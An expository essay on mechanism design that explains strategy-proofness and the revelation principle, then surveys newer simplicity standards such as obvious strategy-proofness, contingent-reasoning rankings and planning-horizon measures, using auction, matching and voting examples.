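# Simplicity versus Implementability in Mechanism Design

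## Why an incentive guarantee has to be understood

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. An auctioneer doesn't know what each bidder is willing to pay, and a school district doesn't know which schools each family prefers, yet both need that information to do their jobs well. The field grew out of work that Leonid Hurwicz began publishing in 1960, and Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it. Much of the research looks for rules under which honesty is in each participant's interest. But participants often fail to see that it is, and rules that make this easier to see can produce fewer outcomes, or less valuable ones. A newer line of research studies this problem.

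A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants say or do into an outcome and, where there is money, into payments. Examples of outcomes in Maskin's Nobel lecture include an electorate's choice of candidate, an auctioneer's division of assets among buyers along with what each buyer pays, and the features of a new house along with the builder's fee. A participant's type is her private information, usually her values or preferences. A choice rule specifies the outcome the designer wants for each possible combination of types, for example "the object goes to whoever values it most".

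Asking people for their types is not enough to carry out a choice rule, because they may gain by lying. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) gives an example. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each trader knows only his or her own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator offers to ask both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, to set a price halfway between them. Suppose the seller's value is really $0. If he admits it, he sells for $10 to a $20 buyer or for $50 to a $100 buyer, an average gain of $30. If he claims $80, he sells only to the $100 buyer, but at $90, which raises his average gain to $45.

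A strategy is a complete plan of what to do in every situation a participant might face. A mechanism implements a choice rule if it produces the rule's outcomes when participants follow recommended strategies that meet some incentive standard. One standard is equilibrium, in which each participant's strategy is best for her as long as everyone else follows theirs. A stricter standard is that every participant has a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good for her as any other whatever the others do. A mechanism that meets this stricter standard is strategy-proof. If participants simply report their types, the dominant strategy is to report truthfully.

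### A bidder with a value of $40

The standard example of a strategy-proof mechanism is the second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey proposed it in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, though stamp dealers had used the same rule since at least 1893. A bidder who values the object at $40 might wonder whether to bid $50 to improve her chances.

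| Highest rival bid | If she bids $40 | If she bids $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | wins, pays $30, gains $10 | wins, pays $30, gains $10 |
| $45 | does not win, gains $0 | wins, pays $45, loses $5 |
| $60 | does not win, gains $0 | does not win, gains $0 |

The two bids lead to different results only when the highest rival bid is $45, and in that case the higher bid loses her money. The same reasoning applies to any other numbers, because her rivals' bids fix the price and her own bid determines only whether she buys at that price. If she bids $40, she buys the object whenever the price is below $40 and never when it is above. Lowering her bid to $35 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $35 and $40, where she misses a profitable purchase.

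To follow this argument, the bidder must hold the rival bid fixed, compare her own two bids, then repeat the comparison for other rival bids, which economists call contingent reasoning. A bidder who skips it sees that $50 wins more often than $40, that the winner pays less than she bid, and that a bid of $50 might gain her $10 while a bid of $40 might gain her nothing. None of this gives her a reason to avoid bidding $50. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Shengwu Li, 2017) models this kind of participant, who knows which results each action might have but cannot compare the results of different actions case by case. Such a participant cannot recognise truthful bidding as her dominant strategy in a second-price auction, and laboratory bidders keep making large errors in it.

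### Other standard procedures

In an ascending auction the price starts low and rises, and each bidder either stays in or drops out for good. The last bidder left buys at the current price. A bidder who values the item at $40 should stay while the price is below $40 and leave once it passes $40. She sees one price at a time and does not have to imagine what anyone else has bid.

Serial dictatorship allocates goods without money by letting participants choose in turn from what remains. Economists call it random priority when a lottery sets the order. An organiser can have people pick one after another, or collect ranked lists in advance and work through them in that order.

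Deferred acceptance matches two sides, such as students and schools. Each student applies to the first school on her list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and a school may drop someone it was holding for a new applicant it ranks higher. When no school rejects anyone, the provisional places become final. The procedure is strategy-proof for the side that applies but not for the side that receives applications.

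In the classic form of top trading cycles, each participant starts out owning one item, say a house. Each points to the owner of the house she likes best, who may be herself. Since everyone points to someone, at least one cycle must form. Everyone in a cycle takes the house of the person she points to and leaves, and the remaining participants repeat the process with the houses that are left. This procedure is also strategy-proof, although few people would guess that from the description.

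### Why the theory treated different games as the same

For decades the field's central tool was the revelation principle, which Myerson explained through a trustworthy mediator. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism that produces the same outcomes. Participants only report their types to the mediator, who works out what each of them would have done in the original mechanism and does it for them. A participant who reports a false type gets what she would have got in the original by acting as if she had that type. By the definition of equilibrium, that would not have helped her, so she can do no better than to report truthfully.

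A sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays her own bid illustrates the construction. Vickrey calculated that if two bidders' values are spread evenly over the same range starting at zero, each bids half her value in equilibrium. A bidder with a value of $40 bids $20. In the direct version, she reports $40, the mediator bids $20 for her, and she pays $20 if she wins. Honest reporting is an equilibrium because the mediator already makes the reduction that each bidder would otherwise make herself.

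When the same construction is applied to the ascending auction, the mediator asks each bidder for her value and stays in on her behalf until the price reaches it. The last remaining bidder pays the price at which the runner-up left, which is the runner-up's reported value, so the result is a sealed-bid second-price auction. Vickrey called the two auctions "logically isomorphic" and used the ease of the ascending auction to argue for the sealed-bid one.

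This equivalence lets a theorist looking for the best mechanism search among direct mechanisms alone, instead of the enormous set of conceivable ones. The prize committee's *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) explains that direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions, and that the researcher translates the solution back into something more realistic afterwards. But the principle guarantees only that honesty is best, not that participants can tell it is. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan's *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (2023) makes the point formally: direct mechanisms are not necessarily simple, so the principle does not carry over to a search for simple games. When the mediator combines a series of visible choices into one report, the participant has to imagine what she would otherwise have watched.

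### From metaphor to literal rules

Early theorists had little reason to worry about whether people understood a mechanism's incentives, because they did not expect anyone to play their mechanisms directly. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, recalls that Hurwicz in 1973 pictured each person in an economy setting dials on a console, with all the dials together determining who produces and trades what. The dials represented everyday purchases, offers and haggling. People can haggle well without recognising their own behaviour in an abstract model, so on this reading it does not matter whether they understand the model's incentives.

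In 1987 Robert Wilson, an economist known for his work on auctions, described a different task, analysing "trading rules that presumably are really common knowledge". On this view, the model uses the actual written rules, which say which bids are allowed and how much the winner pays. Economists soon had to do this in practice. In the 1990s they designed auctions for radio spectrum and reformed the clearinghouse that places American medical graduates in their first jobs, and later they designed systems for school places, electricity and donated food. An incentive guarantee works in such systems only if participants act on it. Li points out that many participants meet the rules only once in their lives and cannot learn by repetition, and that a new format may look like an old one, so people bring habits that no longer suit it.

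A designer can tell people to be honest, but then they have to trust the advice, and organisers have got it wrong. The medical clearinghouse once assured graduates that truthful ranking was in their interest while running deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing, under which truthful ranking is not always best for applicants. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auction. Li thinks both were honest mistakes. Even where the advice is sound, as it now is in the medical match, some applicants disregard it. Participants who can work out for themselves that honesty is best do not need to rely on the organiser's word. Li warns that those who cannot may refuse to take part or may behave in ways that undermine the mechanism.

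Vickrey liked the second-price rule because it spares bidders mental effort. When winners pay their own bids, every bidder must estimate what the object is worth to others and how they will bid. Under the second-price rule, she need only decide what it is worth to her, "at a considerable saving in mental strain", and since taking part requires less effort, more bidders may join. Li's earlier paper adds that nobody gains by spying on rivals. These benefits depend on the bidder knowing that her strategy is dominant. A bidder who does not know this will still put effort into studying her rivals.

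Understanding also matters for fairness, because some participants are better strategists than others. Parents who know how to play a school-choice system can do better than parents who do not, for reasons that have nothing to do with their children. A mechanism that everyone understands removes that advantage. Finally, a designer can predict the results of a mechanism only if participants respond to its incentives as theory assumes. Most researchers in the field accept this argument, though Jiangtao Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, show that a designer may sometimes do better with rules under which she cannot predict how participants will play.

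### What the designer gives up

A simplicity requirement rules out some mechanisms, but a choice rule remains available to the designer as long as at least one mechanism that implements it meets the requirement. One such requirement is that nobody should need contingent reasoning. The designer can still give an object to the person who values it most, at a price equal to the second-highest value, because the ascending auction meets this requirement even though the second-price auction does not. Random priority also remains available, because people can pick in turn. Deferred acceptance does not, except in very restrictive settings, and neither does top trading cycles with three or more participants.

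A stricter simplicity requirement can only shrink the set of choice rules a designer can implement. Pycia and Troyan show that a designer can implement more choice rules when participants plan further ahead than when the mechanism has to work for people who plan only a move or two. Ferraioli and Ventre (2024), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, call this a trade-off between simplicity and implementability. In their framework, any mechanism that works for participants with short foresight also works for those with longer foresight, but the reverse is often not true.

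Plain strategy-proofness is already restrictive. Suppose one seller and one buyer have values that may lie anywhere in a range, the traders get no outside subsidy, and neither may end up worse off by taking part. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson proved that the only strategy-proof mechanisms are then posted prices, in which a price is set without regard to the traders' reports and each trader accepts or refuses it. Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, take this result as a reason to look for a milder standard.

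In Myerson's example of two traders, the cost can be measured in dollars. If the object changed hands whenever the buyer valued it more than the seller, their average joint gain would be $35. No mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium and both traders are willing to take part achieves this. The best one yields $33.33. Its mediator sets a price of $50 when the seller reports $0 and the buyer reports $100. When the reports are $0 and $20, trade happens with probability 5/6 at a price of $20, and when they are $80 and $100, it happens with the same probability at $80. But honesty is best for each trader only if they expect the other to be honest and have not learned the other's report. A $0 seller who learned that the buyer had reported $100 would claim $80 and expect about $67 instead of $50. With a posted price of $10, neither trader has to reason about the other. The average joint gain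 is then $30, the most any single price can achieve, because no price suits both the $20 buyer and the $80 seller.

Three kinds of loss matter. The first is a loss of outcomes, because no posted price can reproduce the mediator's plan, whatever that plan is worth. The second is a loss of value, here $3.33 per meeting. These two need not occur together, because a designer may lose a choice rule but find a substitute almost as valuable, or may lose a rule she wanted for its fairness, which a sum of gains does not measure. The third loss comes from mistakes and occurs mostly under complicated rules. The second-price auction is fully efficient in theory, but if the bidder with a value of $40 bids $50 against a rival who values the object at $45 and bids honestly, the object goes to the wrong person and $5 of value is lost.

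*Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (2011), which studies mechanisms that limit what participants may report, notes that the value lost to simplicity is much easier to calculate than the value saved by it. The value saved depends on how often people make mistakes, which theory alone cannot determine. In Myerson's trading example, the mediator's plan yields an average joint gain of $33.33 if everyone is honest, compared with $30 for the posted price. If two in five $0 sellers wrongly claimed $80 and everyone else were honest, the plan's average gain would fall to $30, matching the posted price. If all $0 sellers did so, it would fall to $25.

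## Measuring simplicity by the reasoning needed about other participants

Li's 2017 paper defines a formal test of simplicity for a participant who cannot compare results case by case. She compares the worst result she could get by following the recommended strategy with the best she could get by doing something else. If the worst result from following it is at least as good as the best alternative, she can follow the recommendation without working out which case she is in.

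### Obvious dominance

A mechanism can be modeled as a tree of moves, in which a decision point is any moment when a participant has to act, defined by everything she has observed up to then. An earliest point of departure between the strategy S that the designer recommends to her and an alternative S′ is a decision point that she could reach by following either strategy and where the two prescribe different actions. The strategies therefore agree at all her earlier decision points on the way there.

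Let c stand for everything she does not control, meaning the other participants' strategies and the results of any lotteries, and let u(S, c) be her payoff given her type. Ordinary dominance requires, for every alternative S′,

> u(S, c) ≥ u(S′, c) for every c.

The same c appears on both sides, which is why checking this takes contingent reasoning. Now let C(I) contain every c under which she could reach decision point I. The strategy S is obviously dominant if, for every S′ and every earliest point of departure I,

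> min u(S, c) ≥ max u(S′, c), with c ranging separately over C(I) on each side.

A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every type of every participant has an obviously dominant strategy. Such a strategy is also dominant in the ordinary sense, because its payoff in any case is at least its worst payoff, which is at least the best payoff of the alternative. Li's definition of ordinary dominance averages over lotteries, but obvious dominance is stricter and treats an unlucky draw the same way as a hostile move by a rival.

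Suppose the bidder who values the object at $40 is in an ascending auction where the auctioneer asks each remaining bidder in turn to raise the price by a dollar or leave for good.

| Decision point | Recommended strategy | Its worst result | Departure | Its best result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending auction, price $30 | stay, and leave once the price passes $40 | $0 | leave now | $0 | yes |
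| Ascending auction, price $41 | leave | $0 | stay | $0 | yes |
| Second-price auction, submitting a bid | bid $40 | $0 | bid $50 | $40 gain | no |
| Second-price auction, submitting a bid | bid $40 | $0 | bid $35 | $40 gain | no |

At a price of $30, a bidder who values the item at $40 does at least as well by staying as by leaving. If she stays and later leaves on time, she either wins at $40 or less or gets nothing, and if she leaves now, she certainly gets nothing. At $41 she can no longer win at a price she is willing to pay, so staying cannot bring a positive payoff. A plan to stay at $30 but drop out at $35 first departs from the recommendation at $35, so the comparison is made there, and staying is again at least as good as leaving. These comparisons assume that she will carry out her own plan to leave, an assumption that stricter measures of simplicity drop.

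In the second-price auction, a bidder has only one decision point, and when she reaches it every rival bid is still possible. If she values the item at $40 but bids $50, and no rival bids above $0, she gains $40. If she bids $40 and someone bids $60, she gains nothing. Honest bidding fails the test because the test compares these two results even though they depend on different rival bids. Li borrows the intuition from the experimenters John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin, who wrote in 1987 that the flaw in overbidding is "far from obvious from the sealed bid procedure".

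### Recognising honesty from a partial description

Li also specified what this kind of participant knows about the mechanism. The participant knows the decision points she might face and their order, the actions open to her at each, and the outcomes that could follow any sequence of her own actions. She does not know how the outcome depends on moves by others that she cannot see.

Suppose she prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to D. She and another participant each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. If the other goes left, she gets A by going left and B by going right. If the other goes right, she gets C by going left and D by going right. Going left is dominant, because she prefers A to B and C to D. But her partial description contains only that left leads to A or C and right leads to B or D. The same description fits a second game in which A and C are swapped,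 so that going left gives her C when the other goes left and A when the other goes right. In that game, going left is a mistake when the other goes left, because she gets C instead of B. She cannot tell the two games apart, so she cannot conclude that left is dominant.

Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every mechanism that fits the same partial description. If the worst-against-best comparison fails at some decision point, then some possible result of the recommended strategy from there is worse than some possible result of a departure. Li constructed another mechanism with the same partial description in which both results arise from the same behaviour by the others, so the departure does better against that behaviour and the recommended strategy is not dominant. Conversely, if a departure does better in some mechanism that fits the description,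 then the same two results are possible at the matching point of the original mechanism, and the comparison fails there.

A third-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, illustrates this for the bidder with a value of $40. In both this auction and the second-price auction, she either wins and pays no more than her bid or loses and pays nothing. If her rivals bid $45 and $20 in a third-price auction, a bid of $50 wins the object for $20, a gain of $20, while bidding her true value gains nothing. A bidder who mistakes a second-price auction for a third-price one therefore has a good reason to overbid. No such confusion could mislead her in an ascending auction, because the same strategy is dominant in every mechanism that looks the same to her.

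The result is useful when participants cannot check parts of the rules. As part of a $19.8 billion spectrum sale in 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission held an auction in which it bought broadcast rights from television stations. It made each station an offer, and the station could either quit and stay on the air or continue. A station that continued either sold at the current price or received a lower offer. To decide which stations it could still buy out, the commission had to fit the remaining ones into channels without interference, a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million potential conflicts. Few bidders had the computing power to check that work, but Li points out that they did not need to. A station that values its rights at $10 million and plans to quit once the offer drops below that will either keep its rights or receive at least $10 million, however the commission's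 software picks the offers.

Organisers can also cheat in ways that no participant can detect. After opening the envelopes in a second-price auction, an auctioneer could invent a bid of $39 and charge the $40 bidder $39 instead of $30. A bidder who suspects this has a reason to bid less than her value. The auctioneer in an ascending auction could also invent rivals, but the $40 bidder's best strategy would still be to stay in until the price reaches $40. Li proved in 2017 that, more generally, an OSP mechanism exists for a choice rule exactly when an organiser could carry out the rule by making each participant only promises whose breach that participant could detect.

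### Why coalitions cannot all gain

An OSP mechanism also resists coalitions, in the sense that no group of participants can depart together from their recommended strategies and leave every member strictly better off. Li proves this by contradiction. Suppose a group could do so, and consider the first member to depart under its plan. Every member has followed the recommended strategy until then, so she is at an earliest point of departure. From there, the group's plan leads to one possible result for her, and honest play by the whole group leads to a worse one. The best result of departing is therefore better than the worst result of following the recommendation, which an OSP mechanism rules out.

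Ordinary strategy-proofness gives no such protection. For example, three neighbours might be deciding on a shared project from which Ann and Bob would each gain $20 and Carl would lose $50. They report their values, the project goes ahead if the total is positive, and each pays for any loss their report causes the other two. Honesty is a dominant strategy. With honest reports the total is −$10, so the project does not go ahead, and Ann and Bob pay nothing and gain nothing. But if both report $60, the total is $70 and the project goes ahead. Neither report alone changes the decision, since the other $60 already outweighs Carl's $50, so neither pays and each gains $20. No OSP mechanism can reproduce this rule's outcomes, because Ann and Bob could always behave in it as if their values were $60 and both gain.

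The converse does not hold. A second-price auction has only one winner, so a group of two or more bidders can never all gain by misreporting, yet the auction is not OSP. Li also assumes that participants cannot pay or punish each other afterwards, so the theorem does not cover a ring of bidders who share the profits later.

### Reasoning about some participants but not others

Strategy-proofness suits participants who can work through every case, OSP suits those who cannot work through any, and several standards fall in between. Luyao Zhang and Dan Levin divide the possible cases into blocks and, within each block, compare the worst outcome of following a strategy with the best outcome of deviating from it. Putting each case in its own block gives ordinary dominance, and putting all cases in one block gives obvious dominance. Ferraioli and Ventre have studied an approach that limits how many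 other participants a person can reason about case by case. A limit of zero gives OSP, and a limit that covers everyone else gives strategy-proofness.

Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, specify which others she can reason about. They divide the participants into groups. Each person takes the strategies of her own group as given, one combination at a time, and treats everyone outside it in the worst-against-best way. If g stands for what her group does and o for what outsiders do, then at each earliest point of departure the condition is

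> min u(S, g, o) ≥ max u(S′, g, o) for each g, with o ranging separately on each side.

They draw the line around groups because members may talk to each other beforehand and come to share an expectation about what each will do, but may know little about outsiders.

Majority voting among three people shows how much difference grouping voters can make. The options are x and y, and the first voter prefers x. No voter can force either result alone, so voting honestly for x could still end in y, and voting for y could still end in x. Honest voting therefore fails Li's test for the first voter, and majority rule among three voters has no OSP mechanism. In an alternative design, the first two voters form a group and vote simultaneously, and the third votes after seeing the tally.

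If the first voter expects her partner to vote for x, her own vote for x secures x, her preferred outcome. If she expects her partner to vote for y, voting for y makes y certain, while voting for x at worst lets the third voter choose y. Voting honestly is therefore at least as good as the alternative in both cases. The third voter's decision is even simpler, because either the result is already settled or the vote is tied and her choice decides it.

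Arribillaga and colleagues prove that if a choice rule passes the group test for one division into groups, it also passes for any division that merges some of those groups. They also identify a broad class of games in which every dominant strategy passes the test, so a designer who works within that class only has to check ordinary dominance. For votes between two options, they characterise the rules that treat voters alike and pass the test.

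To use this standard, a designer has to know who has been talking to whom. The standard also leaves many mechanisms unranked. For example, one mechanism may be simple when the first and second voters form a group and another when the second and third do, and neither grouping is coarser than the other.

### Counting the options that survive

Lea Nagel and Roberto Saitto, in a paper forthcoming in *Econometrica*, rank all strategy-proof mechanisms on one scale by the contingent reasoning participants need to recognise their dominant strategies. Linchen Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, gives a simplified version of the construction, which has three steps.

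The first step is to merge two consecutive decision points of the same participant unless she learns something in between that rules out a payoff she could still have got by playing her dominant strategy. Without this step, a designer could make a mechanism look simpler by splitting one choice into several. For example, an auctioneer could ask a bidder whether her bid is more than $1, then more than $2, and so on, while revealing nothing about her rivals. Each question has only two answers, but the bidder is still choosing a sealed bid.

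The next step removes options at each remaining decision point. An option's possible payoffs are all those that could follow it, whatever the participant does later and whatever the others do. An option is evidently never better than another if its highest possible payoff is no greater than the other's lowest. The procedure removes such options one at a time until no more can be removed. A mechanism's complexity is the largest number of options left at any decision point of any type of any participant, so the lowest possible score is 1.

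In one of Zhang's examples, a bidder in a second-price auction values the object at $3.50. She can bid any whole number of dollars from zero to seven. The object stays unsold if the top bids tie, so she wins only if she bids more than everyone else. Her dominant bid is $4.

| Bid | Payoffs that could follow |
|---|---|
| $0 | $0 |
| $1 | $0, $3.50 |
| $2 | $0, $2.50, $3.50 |
| $3 | $0, $1.50, $2.50, $3.50 |
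| $4 | $0, $0.50, $1.50, $2.50, $3.50 |
| $5 | all of these, and −$0.50 |
| $6 | all of these, and −$1.50 |
| $7 | all of these, and −$2.50 |

A bid of $0 never wins, so its highest payoff is $0. That is no greater than the lowest payoff of a $1 bid, so the $0 bid is eliminated. Each of the other bids could yield $3.50 but could also yield $0 or less, so none of them eliminates another. Seven bids remain. The count is also 7 for any other value between $0 and $7, so the auction's complexity is 7.

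In an ascending auction with the same prices, she only chooses between staying and leaving. Her decision points do not merge while the price is below her value, because she learns from each new price that she has not won at the previous one. At a price of $2, neither option is ruled out, because leaving gives $0, while staying could bring a profit or, if she later stays too long, a loss. The complexity is 2, which is above the lowest score because she still has to trust herself to leave on time.

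The ranking is most useful where no OSP mechanism exists. Suppose a seller has two identical items. One bidder values a first item at $40 and a second at $25, and her only rival values them at $35 and $20. Vickrey's rule gives the items to the two highest bids, $40 and $35, and charges each winner the bid she displaces. Without the bidder, the rival would get both items, so she displaces the rival's $20 bid. She pays $20 and gains $20. In the sealed version she has to choose two bids at once, and if bids are whole dollars from $0 to $7, she has 36 possible pairs.

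Lawrence Ausubel's 2004 auction reaches the same result with a rising price. Bidders say how many items they want at each price, and a bidder secures an item at the current price as soon as her rivals together want fewer items than are for sale. At $20, the rival drops from two items to one, and the bidder secures her first item at that price. At $25, she gives up on a second item, and the rival secures his at that price.

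This auction is still not OSP. At a price of $10 she should keep asking for two items, but in the worst case the rival holds out and she gets nothing. If she drops to one item, the rival might drop out at that moment and she would get one for $10, a gain of $30. This problem does not arise with a single item, because a bidder who reduces her demand has left the auction. Nagel and Saitto show that, on their measure, Ausubel's auction is the simplest way to reach the Vickrey outcome when there are many units.

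### What a designer can do with each

A yes-or-no standard such as OSP gives a designer a defined set of mechanisms to search. Golowich and Li (2021), in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, show that if the choice rule comes as a complete table of payoffs, an algorithm can decide whether an OSP mechanism for it exists, and build one if it does, in time polynomial in the size of the table. The table can be enormous, since ten bidders with eight possible values each need more than a billion rows. If the rule comes instead as a compact logical circuit, the question is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The corresponding questions about ordinary strategy-proofness are about as hard. Li proved that an OSP mechanism remains OSP after deleting every branch that play never reaches when all types follow their recommended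 strategies, so a designer can leave mechanisms with such branches out of the search.

When no OSP mechanism implements a designer's choice rule, OSP doesn't help her choose among the mechanisms that do. She can use Nagel and Saitto's ranking to choose the least demanding one, for example to implement the Vickrey outcome for many units. Nagel and Saitto have also ranked mechanisms that produce stable matches, in which no applicant and school would both prefer each other to what they have. A designer can also accept a somewhat higher count to get something else she wants, such as more revenue. The ranking agrees with OSP whenever OSP distinguishes two mechanisms.

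The scores on Nagel and Saitto's scale are harder to interpret than the order in which it ranks mechanisms. The scale measures how much contingent reasoning a mechanism requires, not how often people will make mistakes. Because it uses the same worst-against-best comparison as OSP, some games that most people would find easy get high scores. The scores also depend on how finely the designer divides the options. If the auction for the $3.50 bidder allowed half-dollar bids, its complexity would rise from 7 to 14, though few bidders would find it twice as hard.

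## Measuring simplicity by how far ahead participants must plan

In some chess positions, White can force a win. Her winning strategy is then obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no departure from it can do better. Yet Li notes that players often miss winning strategies that computers have found. White must work out a long sequence of her own moves, even though she does not have to reason case by case about Black's replies. Someone picking an item in a serial dictatorship moves only once, so she has nothing to plan.

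### Partial plans

Pycia and Troyan measure simplicity by how much of her own future a participant has to plan. Each time she acts, she can plan for only some of her later decision points, which they call her planning horizon. Her partial strategic plan names an action for now and an action for each later point within the horizon. It leaves everything beyond the horizon open, and she may make a new plan at her next turn. The plan is simply dominant if

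> the worst result of following the plan ≥ the best result of taking any other action now.

The worst result allows for anything other participants or lotteries might do, and anything she might do at points the plan leaves open. The best result allows for anything that anyone, including her, might do after the other action. Three planning horizons matter most.

| Her horizon | Name of the standard | A game that meets it |
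|---|---|---|
| All her future moves | Obviously strategy-proof (OSP) | Chess, for White in a winning position |
| Only her next move | One-step simple | An ascending auction |
| No future moves | Strongly obviously strategy-proof (SOSP) | A take-it-or-leave-it price |

The last case is the easiest to check. If a bidder values an object at $40 and the price is $25, she gains $15 by accepting and nothing by refusing, and none of her later moves can change either result.

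### An ascending auction, one step at a time

In an ascending auction, the same bidder needs to look only one move ahead. Suppose the price starts at $1 and rises by a dollar each time she has to decide.

| Price | Her plan | Possible results of the plan | Best result of doing the opposite now |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | stay, leave at $2 | gain of $39, or $0 | $0 |
| $2 | stay, leave at $3 | gain of $38, or $0 | $0 |
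| $40 | stay, leave at $41 | $0 | $0 |
| $41 | leave | $0 | $0 |

At $1 the bidder plans to leave at $2, but when the price gets there she stays and plans to leave at $3. She abandons nearly every plan she makes, yet her actions are exactly those of the optimal strategy. Pycia and Troyan do not regard her as irrational, because she can treat each plan as an argument that staying now is at least as good as leaving now, knowing that she may revise it. They connect this to a distinction that the statistician Leonard Savage drew in 1954 between "look before you leap", which standard game theory follows, and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", which their model follows.

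The auction is not SOSP. A bidder who cannot plan even her next move might stay at $1 and keep staying until she wins at $60, a loss of $20, whereas she would lose nothing by leaving. Leaving at $1 also fails the test, because staying might win her the object for $1. A posted price avoids this problem, and Pycia and Troyan point out that its incentives hold even for people who worry about making mistakes later or whose preferences change over time.

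The planning a mechanism requires can also differ between participants. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, studied a procedure that could divide 20 hours of tutoring between two teaching assistants. Both start at 10 hours, and each may ask to move up or down by one. If one asks to move up and the other down, their hours keep shifting by one in those directions until either of them stops the process. An assistant who wants 9 hours should ask to move down and then stop at 9. She has to plan that next move, because if she fails to stop she could end up with no hours. An assistant who wants 3 hours doesn't need to plan at the start. If she asks to move down, her worst possible outcome is staying at 10, which is also the best she can get by asking for anything else. In their experiment, subjects chose the dominant action more often at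 points where it required no planning.

### When one step is not enough

Brown and colleagues also describe a small game that separates the three standards, shown here with dollar amounts. Ann has up to three turns, and at each she can take or pass. If she takes at her first turn, she gets $5 or nothing, depending on Bob. If she passes, Bob either ends the game, which gives her $6, or lets it continue to her second turn. If she passes again, Bob either ends the game, which gives her $7, or lets it continue to her third turn, where passing gives her $10. The versions of the game differ only in what she gets by taking at her second or third turn, and passing every time is dominant in each version.

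| Taking at the second turn | Taking at the third turn | Later moves she must plan at her first turn |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $3 | two |
| $2 | $6 | one |
| $6 | $6 | none |

In the first version, Ann cannot justify her first pass by planning one move ahead. If she plans to take at her second turn, she may get only $2. If she plans to pass there, she has not yet planned her third turn, where she might take the $3. Both amounts are less than the $5 she might get by taking now. A plan to pass all three times guarantees at least $6, so the game is OSP but not one-step simple. In the second version, a plan to pass twice is enough, because she then gets at least $6 whatever happens afterwards. In the third, passing always gives her at least $6, so she needs no plan.

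Pycia and Troyan give an example of a much longer game, in which two people choose from 100 objects. At her first move, one of them can take her second-favourite object or pass. Passing is obviously dominant, but she may not get another chance to take that object, or a chance to take her favourite, until many moves later, and in the meantime she can take only objects she likes less. She has to look far ahead to know that passing is safe. One-step simplicity excludes this game and chess but admits the ascending auction.

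### What a longer horizon gives the designer

If a partial plan is simply dominant, any longer plan that extends it is simply dominant too. The longer plan fixes more of the participant's own moves, so its worst result can't be worse than under the shorter plan, and the best result of departing stays the same. A mechanism that works for people with short foresight therefore also works for people with longer foresight.

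Pycia and Troyan prove that the reverse fails at every length. For any two horizons, there is some setting and some choice rule that the designer can implement only with the longer one. For example, an ascending auction can give an object to the bidder who values it most if bidders can plan one move ahead. No SOSP mechanism, which requires no planning ahead, can do this with two or more bidders who each have at least three possible values, under an assumption about preferences discussed below. For longer horizons, the proof uses games that give each participant one object without money, with further rounds of offers for each extra move of foresight.

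However, relying on participants to plan further ahead does not always let the designer implement more choice rules. In settings with payments where each participant either gets something or does not, such as a single-item auction, one-step simple mechanisms can implement every choice rule that OSP mechanisms can.

### Games that look the same up to the horizon

Pycia and Troyan extend Li's result about partial descriptions to shorter horizons. In their version, a participant knows the decision points within her horizon, their order, the actions open to her at each, and the results that could follow each action. She may be wrong about everything else, including who the other players are and what she will have to decide later. A plan is simply dominant exactly when, in every game that fits this knowledge, she does at least as well by following it as by starting with any other action, whatever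 the others do.

Suppose the $40 bidder can see only one move ahead when the price is $30. She knows that if she stays now and leaves next time, she will either win at $30 or get nothing. She may be mistaken about what happens if she stays twice. She might go on making decisions, or the auctioneer might pick one of the possible results at random. In either case, staying now and planning to leave next time is safe. An organiser can therefore explain such a mechanism as it goes along, telling each participant what she can do now and at her next turn.

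### Holding participants to their plans

Ferraioli and Ventre define a stricter standard, k-step OSP, in which a participant plans k later moves, and these must be the moves she will actually make. At each decision point, she assumes that she will follow the recommended strategy now and at her next k turns, and that after this she might do anything still open to her. The worst result under these assumptions must be at least as good as the best result of departing from that strategy now.

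They illustrate it with an ascending auction in which values can be $1, $2, $3, $4 or $5. A bidder with a value of $4 first has to decide at a price of $2. Under both standards in the table below, she plans one move ahead.

| Price | One-step simple plan | Its worst result | 1-step OSP plan | Its worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | stay, leave at $3 | $0 | stay, stay at $3 | loss of $1 |
| $3 | stay, leave at $4 | $0 | stay, stay at $4 | loss of $1 |
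| $4 | stay, leave at $5 | $0 | stay, leave at $5 | $0 |

With a value of $4, she will stay at $3, so Ferraioli and Ventre do not let her justify staying at $2 by planning to leave at $3. Her honest plan covers the decisions at $2 and $3. After that she might stay at $5 and win, for a loss of $1, whereas she loses nothing by leaving at $2. The auction is therefore one-step simple but not 1-step OSP. To pass Ferraioli and Ventre's test at $2, she has to plan three later moves, ending with leaving at $5.

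### How many questions a participant can face

Ferraioli and Ventre's main theorem covers yes-or-no allocations with money, where each participant's type is a single number, such as her value for an object. They prove that a designer can rewrite any k-step OSP mechanism of this kind so that each participant answers at most k + 2 questions. The last question can only separate either the highest or the lowest of her remaining possible values from the rest.

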